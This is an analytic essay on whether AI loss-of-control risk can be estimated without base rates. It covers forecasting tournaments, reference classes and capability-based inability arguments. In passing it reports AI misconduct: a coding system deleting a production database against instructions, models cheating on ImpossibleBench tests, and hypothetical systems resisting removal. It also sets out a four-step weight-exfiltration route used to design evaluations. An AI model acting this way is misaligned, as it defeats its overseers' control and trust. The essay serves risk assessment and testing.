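# Missing base rates for AI loss of control, and the reply from what models cannot do

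## What is the dispute about?

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments, researchers and AI companies study it because a capable system that nobody could stop might do damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Nothing of that size has happened, so a regulator cannot estimate how likely it is from past cases, as she could with plane crashes. People disagree about what follows from this lack of cases. Sceptics conclude that the danger is too speculative to guide law or the testing of models, and some add that earlier alarms about technology mostly came to nothing. Others reply, without estimating the probability, that a model cannot cause the harm by a route that includes a step it cannot perform.

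### Base rates, reference classes and priors

An insurer estimates a new customer's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100,000 people drive in her city and 5,000 of them had an accident last year. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, is 5%. The city's drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that the insurer treats as comparable. If the customer is 23, he could instead use the city's 10,000 drivers under 25. If 600 of them had an accident, the base rate is 6%. Both figures are valid. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, also start from car insurance. They suggest that estimates from different data sets might vary by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

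A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the specific evidence about it. The insurer's prior for this customer is 6%. Suppose a tracking device in her car then records a lot of hard braking, which is three times as common among drivers who go on to have an accident as among those who do not. The odds triple, from 6:94 to 18:94, and the probability rises to about 16%. If his prior had been 0.1%, the same evidence would have raised the probability only to 0.3%. Similarly, two people can agree about every experiment on AI systems and still reach very different probabilities because they started from different priors.

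An insurer's table for AI catastrophes would have no accidents in it. People also disagree about whether its rows should be years, AI models, or new technologies in general.

### From a deleted database to extinction

People use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers mean a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory, others mean a gradual increase in dependence on AI, and others mean faults in present-day products. An AI policy practitioner interviewed in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Under a loose definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails already counts as loss of control.

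Official definitions also differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a stricter test, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, applies both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case because the users could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's does not because they easily regained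 control.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They rated those 12 on severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. They used these ratings to define three degrees of loss of control.

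| Degree | What happens | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people can stop at little or no cost | Below about $1.4 billion in economic loss | An AI agent buys a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest offer |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between that figure and an existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal; recovery is slow |
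| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 American government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict, and the least costly of the 12 came to about $30 billion. Because none fell below the threshold, they proposed that a Deviation should not count as loss of control, though they acknowledged that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

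The scheme is useful, but its two scales are not fully independent. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same estimate of financial cost for both scales, and the graph in effect ranks scenarios by that cost. It can't properly place an event that was very hard to stop but by luck did little damage. Stix and colleagues also warn that none of the boundaries is exact.

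Two terms cover most of the argument. A *loss-of-control incident* is an event in which an AI system violates its operators' instructions or limits and the harm is contained or reversible. A *catastrophic loss of control* is one in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control, regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult, and the harm is very large. The deleted database is a loss-of-control incident, while strict loss of control and the worst Bounded cases count as catastrophic.

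Much of the dispute depends on whether "loss of control" means a catastrophe or an incident. The claim that it has never happened is true only of catastrophes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a summit in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. He was referring to a break-in by AI agents that their developer managed to stop. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses the phrase only for situations in which humans cannot steer the system away from bad outcomes, and excludes single unsanctioned acts in controlled tests. If a sceptic and a worried researcher haven't agreed on which meaning they are using, they can keep contradicting each other even when both are right.

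### Threat models and the tests that come from them

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm and by which steps. In one common kind, a person causes the harm, having the motive and taking most of the steps. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon asks a chatbot for help with the parts he does not understand, then does the laboratory work himself.

In a loss-of-control threat model, an AI system's own actions cause harm that no one asked for, because the system malfunctions or pursues an aim its developers did not intend. This does not require malice or consciousness. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count a catastrophe as caused by AI systems if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. They add that AI and human causes can mix, as when a system works with a human who has bad intentions.

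Most threat models of this sort require several conditions to hold at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, lists a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has a similar list, borrowed from criminology: a misaligned motive, a harm-enabling capability, and the ability to keep going despite monitoring. The lists differ in their third item. An operator can fix a permissive environment, but the ability to evade monitors belongs to the model, so it is one more capability to test for.

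Getting from a threat model to a test takes some work. Clymer and colleagues start by breaking the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into definite outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the developer's server. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it. A red team, meaning a group whose job is to think like the adversary, then lists the strategies by which the outcome could come about. For escaped weights, one such strategy might run as follows:

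1. The model finds credentials for the storage where its weights sit.
2. It moves a very large file past the company's network controls.
3. It pays for computers somewhere else.
4. It starts a working copy there and keeps it running.

Each of these steps is necessary for this route, although another route may exist. The red team next designs a proxy task for the steps it wants to check. For the first step, testers might build a sealed imitation of a company network, leave a credential somewhere in it, and see whether the model finds and uses it. The task has to be designed so that a model that fails it could not manage the real step either. The testers also have to try hard to make the model succeed, if necessary by training it on human demonstrations. This is called elicitation, and without it the model may fail a task that it is able to do.

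Developers and public testing institutes cannot repeat the exercise for every imaginable scenario, so researchers look for capabilities and tendencies that many threat models share. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) draws eight from the literature, including strategic deception, situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances) and autonomous replication. *A Behavioural Framework* lists 13 narrower aspects. Companies also set thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

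The people who draw up such lists of capabilities disagree about how well they match the threat. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a system would need for loss of control, or how much of each. Researchers disagree even about whether self-replication is strictly necessary in the scenarios built around it. Stix and colleagues also observed that the companies' thresholds are not framed in terms of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. Testing for capabilities suits the active kind better, because it requires unusual skills that testers can look for, while the passive kind may require little beyond what commercial products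 already do.

### Can do and tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when its testers prompt it well, equip it and train it for the task. Propensity is how often it does something it is capable of, in given conditions. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench shows the difference. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) cites the benchmark's finding that cheating fell from 54% to 9% once the model had the option of aborting the task. The option reduced the model's propensity to cheat without changing its capability to do so.

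Low propensity and missing capability therefore support different kinds of reassurance. A low propensity holds for the conditions tested, and the ImpossibleBench figures show how much a single change in those conditions can shift it. If a model lacks the capability to do something, it does it at a rate of zero, regardless of its inclinations.

### The positions

The *base-rate objection* is that catastrophic loss of control has never occurred and is unlike anything that has, so no past frequency gives its probability and any estimate is a guess. On this view, a government should not burden people because of a guess, and threat models based on one are a poor guide to what testers should spend their time on.

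The *counter-prior* goes further and assigns a low probability instead of leaving it blank, on the grounds that people have often predicted disaster from new technologies and have mostly been wrong. Evidence of danger from AI then has to be strong enough to overcome that record, as the hard braking had to overcome the insurer's 0.1%.

The *capability-conditional reply* uses inability arguments, which hold that if a model cannot perform a step necessary for one route to harm, it cannot cause harm by that route, whatever the base rate. The reply does not give a probability of harm. Because the argument applies only while the model is unable to perform the step, testers have a reason to check whether it can.

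A developer can build an inability argument into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues still want a safety case to show that the chance of catastrophe during a deployment is below some acceptable level (their example is 0.1%). An inability argument is one way to justify such a claim without any record of past catastrophes.

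The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests about whether the base rate is missing. Stix and colleagues explicitly give no numerical estimate of the risk, though they think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as "weakly plausible" and explain that this rating grades the studies and is not a probability. The UN panel does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control either, according to the summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and the sceptics disagree with it on that point.

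Narayanan and Kapoor raised the objection in 2024, when there were hardly any incidents to discuss. As late as November 2025, Stix and colleagues illustrated Deviation with a deleted database and an unrequested purchase. Incident reports began to accumulate in 2026, though there have still been no catastrophes. Bouke found 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 that had a primary source, such as the developer's own account. The Loss of Control Observatory counts reported incidents much more liberally. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

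## Why do sceptics say the probability cannot be estimated?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a government cannot justify its AI policy by citing someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking for the evidence. They think a forecaster can respond only by counting similar past cases (induction), calculating the probability from a reliable theory (deduction), or asking people to trust her judgement (subjective estimation). They argue that all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

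Other researchers count more methods than this. Beard, Rowe and Fox evaluate ten in an article that Seth Baum replies to in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. The two counts don't really conflict, because Narayanan and Kapoor are counting kinds of justification. A survey of experts, for example, still collects people's judgements, however carefully someone runs it.

### Induction without a reference class

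Induction works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, but it is harder to apply to political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. They consider the probability of extinction by AI much harder to estimate. They think the classes people have proposed for it, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

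They concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has one correct reference class. The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and frequencies may differ between them. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the 23-year-old driver, that means using the 6% rate for drivers under 25 rather than the 5% rate for all drivers in the city.

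The rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the young driver has a small electric car, and 3% of people with such cars had an accident last year. The insurer has good figures for her age and for her car, but not for the combination, because he has records of only four people under 25 who drive one. According to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, most philosophers hold that he can infer nothing. The paper argues that he can often still draw a reasonable conclusion.

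Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises for the main interpretations that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to base the belief on, and different facts give different numbers. Hájek's remedy was to treat conditional probabilities as the basic kind. A probability of "6%, given that she is under 25" makes sense, and the problem arises only when someone asks for her probability without any "given".

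If uniqueness comes in degrees, "there is no reference class" means that the available classes are too unlike AI extinction to give a useful number. Reasonable people can dispute that judgement. The same objection applies to low estimates. A person who calls the risk negligible because nothing like it has ever happened has also chosen a reference class and needs to justify it.

### Deduction without a theory

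There is no record of asteroids destroying civilisations either, but scientists can still estimate the risk. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimate because it concerns a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.

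Some researchers have tried to calculate parts of the answer anyway. Several have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would perform as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these assumptions are much shakier than those used for asteroids, and that even a correct estimate would not tell us whether people could control the system.

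Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and Rose Hadshar reproduces his figures in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building sufficiently advanced systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people then have strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to deploy, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then seek power on a scale that does, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying all four gives about 14%.

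The multiplication is sound, but the four inputs are still judgements. Lowering all four by 15 percentage points would give a result of 4%, and raising them all by 15 points would give 33%. Breaking the problem up makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't provide a theory like the one behind the asteroid calculation.

### Subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster without a reference class or a theory can only guess. Their main evidence is how widely the guesses vary, even in what they consider the best forecasting exercise on the subject up to 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, whose unusually good records are mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and 89 experts on various risks. They worked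 in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
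| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Estimates within each group varied widely around the median. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower quartile was too small for Narayanan and Kapoor to distinguish from zero on the published graph. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that, with seven people left out, the 5th and 95th percentiles for the two groups combined were roughly one in a million and 37%.

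Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the report on the tournament, found that months of argument produced minimal convergence on any of the risks and that forecasters disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the forecasters gave. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they saw no special knowledge or quantitative model in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

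The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about what would happen after very advanced AI arrived, rather than whether it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the wording of the questions differed a little.

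The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Because the organisers sought out people who disagreed, the gap is weak evidence of how divided opinion is in general.

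In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. These figures can be compared only loosely with the 12% for catastrophe in 2022, because the panel was different and the new question specified the speed of progress, and not at all with the 3% for extinction. The new figures do not suggest that experts' estimates rose between 2022 and 2026, although AI improved enormously in that time.

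The same survey included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert (62%) and the median superforecaster (70%) gave similar probabilities, though both could be wrong. Their near agreement fits the idea that uniqueness is a matter of degree, because disasters of this size have many more precedents than extinction.

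### Why a good track record doesn't help

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies trusting a forecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk when she can't explain it, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different. They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

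A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If an event's true probability is 0.5%, and F says 0.5% while G says 1%, F scores about 0.005 better when the event doesn't happen. When it happens, G scores about 0.69 better because she gave it twice the probability. Weighted by how often each result occurs, F's average advantage on this event is about 0.0015. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and F and G give identical forecasts on all the others. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is only about 0.000025.

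Luck affects the scores much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts varies by chance by roughly √(0.1/N). With 10,000 forecasts that is 0.003, more than a hundred times F's advantage. It takes 100 million forecasts to reduce it to about 0.00003, the same order of magnitude as the advantage.

The Brier score requires even more forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squaring makes small errors smaller still, so F's average advantage falls to about 0.0000003 and the number of forecasts needed rises to around a trillion. In general, if G's lowest forecast is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

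The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events, so chance affects their scores differently. In a tournament, everyone usually answers the same questions, and most of the luck cancels out. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score (this figure is not in the essay). Around 1,000 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About five of those events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten. A test of only such rare events could therefore detect G's exaggeration with around 1,000 questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "simply empirically undetectable".

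In practice, though, the sceptics are right about the track records that exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a tournament of 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the institute first checked the results. It reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the best short-term forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

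The results give less support to their suggestion that, if anyone's numbers deserved weight, it was the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. They had also given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Underestimating progress doesn't prove that the superforecasters underestimated the danger, but it removes a reason to prefer their low risk estimates.

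### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are inflated. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their effect on the figures.

Sceptics also argue that scoring rules can push forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to report a figure towards the upper end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. Her middle value is 0.01%, but her expected score is best if she reports the average, about 0.34%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we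 mean by her true belief.

This is their least convincing point. If she thinks those three levels of risk are equally likely, she should expect the catastrophe in about 0.34% of such cases, and an insurer who based her premium on 0.01% would lose money. The average is higher because even a small chance of a large risk raises it, and a government would want to know about that chance.

### In defence of the numbers

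Narayanan and Kapoor object to the quality of these particular estimates and to what governments do with them. Their objection doesn't depend on claiming that unique events can't have probabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander defends assigning such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, with examples that include a landing on Mars before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him.

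Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied directly to the sceptics in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that numbers make those claims clear enough to discuss. Her example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

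The example shows that numbers can be useful when experts disagree and the news is confusing. It gives weaker support to estimates of extinction, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering, and the forecasters learned within three months whether they were right.

Hickman also argues that numbers show what would change someone's mind. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and moves only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because an event she gave a 1% chance can multiply her estimate by at most 100, to one in 10,000. The mistake supports Hickman's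 case, since nobody could have spotted it if the first person had only said "extremely unlikely".

A compromise is to give a range instead of a single number. In the online discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant proposes widening the range steadily as an event becomes less like anything that has happened before. This avoids false precision, but for AI extinction the range might run from almost nothing to over 10%. A government could conclude from it only that nobody had shown the risk to be zero, and would not know whether to ignore the problem or make it a priority.

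The strongest reply to the sceptics is that if no evidence supports 10%, none supports 0.001% either, and not knowing the probability is no reason to act as if it were low. Narayanan and Kapoor are not entirely consistent about this. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That implies an optimist's estimate would be around 0.015%, but they don't say how anyone could support that figure. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a prediction about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

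### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that low estimates of extinction risk are uncertain too. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Campaigners use high estimates to argue for such limits, for example on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The campaigners must therefore justify their numbers, they argue, while people who oppose the limits don't have to justify a low one. If somebody used low estimates to argue for restrictions, that person would have to justify them.

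The sceptics' claim is about political legitimacy, and it has some force. The expected harm from a catastrophe is so large that small changes in its probability can seem to justify almost anything. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. If officials can't say which figure is closer to the truth, a company that has to give up its business because of the higher one has a fair complaint.

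But a government can't work out how large the risk is from a rule about who has to make the case, and it still has to choose. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a safety rule costs $20 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. The safety rule pays for itself if the chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it because of the cost is treating the chance as lower than that, even if no official says so. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government may reject it to protect freedom instead. In that case, the government should admit that it might be accepting a large risk to do so.

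It is also unclear whose freedom counts. A company that builds a dangerous system puts other people at risk, mostly without their consent. In other industries, the state often requires whoever creates a hazard to show that it is acceptably safe. A drug company, for example, has to test a new medicine before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that regulators have long experience of harmful drugs but none of AI systems causing extinction. That reply relies on the missing reference class again, so deciding who bears the burden of proof can't settle the dispute independently.

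The principle works best against burdensome restrictions that depend heavily on one high estimate, and is much weaker against measures that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Does the objection reach capability testing?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a narrower argument than many uses of it suggest. It does not object to academic forecasting of extinction, or to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions. It even supports forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on tests or effects on the economy, because these events happen often enough to show who is good at predicting them.

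A capability test doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. If testers give a model 200 attempts to find a hidden password in an imitation company network and it succeeds 30 times, they have measured a success rate of 15% in those conditions. The reference class is the set of attempts, and another team can repeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor call for better tests of this general kind, based on real tasks, because they think exam-style benchmarks reveal little about what AI can do in the world. Their criticism of benchmarks gives no reason to stop looking for dangerous capabilities.

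The missing base rate matters when deciding which capabilities to test for, because it means weighing a threat of unknown probability against fraud and other harms that have already happened. But a few weeks of testing doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly applies. Testers need only a plausible account of how the capability could contribute to harm, and a test whose result could change what they do next.

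The objection has more force once a test result leads to a restriction. If a regulator blocks a model's release because the model found the password, the developer can ask how often that ability leads to a catastrophe, and nobody has a frequency to give. Developers face the same difficulty when they claim a system is safe. A company that promises to keep the chance of catastrophe during a deployment below 0.1% has to explain where its number comes from, just as a campaigner has to explain an estimate of 10%.

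## Can any past events stand in as a reference class?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the fullest attempt to find a reference class. He looked for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work). He used them to estimate the chance that such a system would cause human extinction and the share of the world's resources it would come to control. The work won one of two second prizes among 135 entries in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and Freitas-Groff calls his work "a rough, non-academic exercise".

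The method comes from research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people usually predict more realistically from similar past cases than from the details of the current one. Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it, and Freitas-Groff wanted to supply that base rate.

He sorted his estimates into six groups. The figures below cover the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, and the means reflect weights he chose.

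| Class | What he measured | Range | Mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Humans are almost the only case |
| Known extinction risks | Chance that each one ends humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | Most of these threats, such as asteroids, pursue no goals |
| States and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | They consist of people, and the measure is not extinction |
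| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | None ever has, so the prior matters a great deal |
| AI systems to date | Chance that they kill everyone | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% | Very few deaths to extrapolate from |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | A car recall is very unlike a catastrophe |

The top figure for AI systems differs from the 0.104% in his summary, which repeats his ten-year figure. His highest annual estimate implies about 0.5% over 50 years.

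Freitas-Groff gets a chance of extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the reference classes. The arithmetic mean across the classes is about 4%, and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. A few high estimates can pull up the arithmetic mean, while very low estimates have much more influence on the geometric mean. If one class gave 10% and another 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would be about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%. People can reasonably defend either average, and the choice between them alone changes his answer more than a hundredfold.

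The date in his headline is also imprecise, because his tables count years from the arrival of superhuman AI. They give the risk by 2070 only if such AI had arrived by about 2020. A forecast for 2070 would have to include the chance that nobody builds such a system in time.

His figures for control of resources are much higher, which surprised him. He estimates that superhuman AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people have now. Part of the reason is that large transfers of control, unlike human extinction, have happened before. American governments, for example, spend the equivalent of about 44% of the country's GDP. But control in this sense can be harmless or even good, as when an AI system runs much of an economy in the way its owners want. Freitas-Groff comes closest to estimating the risk of catastrophic loss of control when he suggests that the risk of a permanent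 loss of human power lies between his figures for extinction and those for control.

### The same extinctions, different frequencies

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species. This class matches a familiar argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that gorillas' fate now depends on humans because humans are cleverer, and that humans' fate could likewise depend on a superintelligent machine.

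One of his starting points is an estimate that half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the frequency is 50%. But as far as he knows, other intelligent species have appeared without wiping anything out. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape, including humans, gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. These figures differ only because each uses a different definition of an intelligent species.

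He also had to decide how fast an AI system would act. Humans took thousands of years to have these effects. If superhuman AI took as long, it would cause essentially no extinctions in its first 50 years, so he multiplies the human-based figures by zero. If its speed depends on how many computations it can perform, he expects it to get through the equivalent of that history within 50 years, and he leaves the figures unchanged. He gives the two assumptions equal weight, which means that what looks like a count of extinct species also depends on a guess about future AI.

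The differences between regions may be more useful than the average. People reached Australia and the Americas suddenly, and they seem to have killed off between 62% and 80% of the megafauna there, compared with only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This fits the worry that a sudden jump in AI capability would be more dangerous than a gradual one. But people design AI and can test it before release, while the megafauna had no such control over humans. Freitas-Groff accepts that people's ability to design AI could make his figures too high, though he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low.

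The classes with the lowest figures also depend on assumptions. The highest estimate among the known extinction risks, 0.056% over 50 years, is for bioterrorism, and it extrapolates from smaller attacks to one that kills eight billion people. For AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, all from before the much larger counts of 2025 and 2026. He fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls to estimate the annual chance of eight billion deaths. A normal curve, which makes very large events practically impossible, gave zero, while a Pareto curve, which allows for much larger extremes, gave up to about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, and he considers this class uninformative about extinction.

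### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

The most obvious reference class for superhuman AI is earlier inventions, none of which has caused human extinction. But an observed frequency of 0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero, just as a driver with no accidents in three years could still have one tomorrow.

Laplace's rule of succession begins by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After s events in n cases, the estimated rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) with no events. The Jeffreys estimate begins with a prior that favours rates close to 0 or 100%, and is (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 0.5/(n + 1) with no events.

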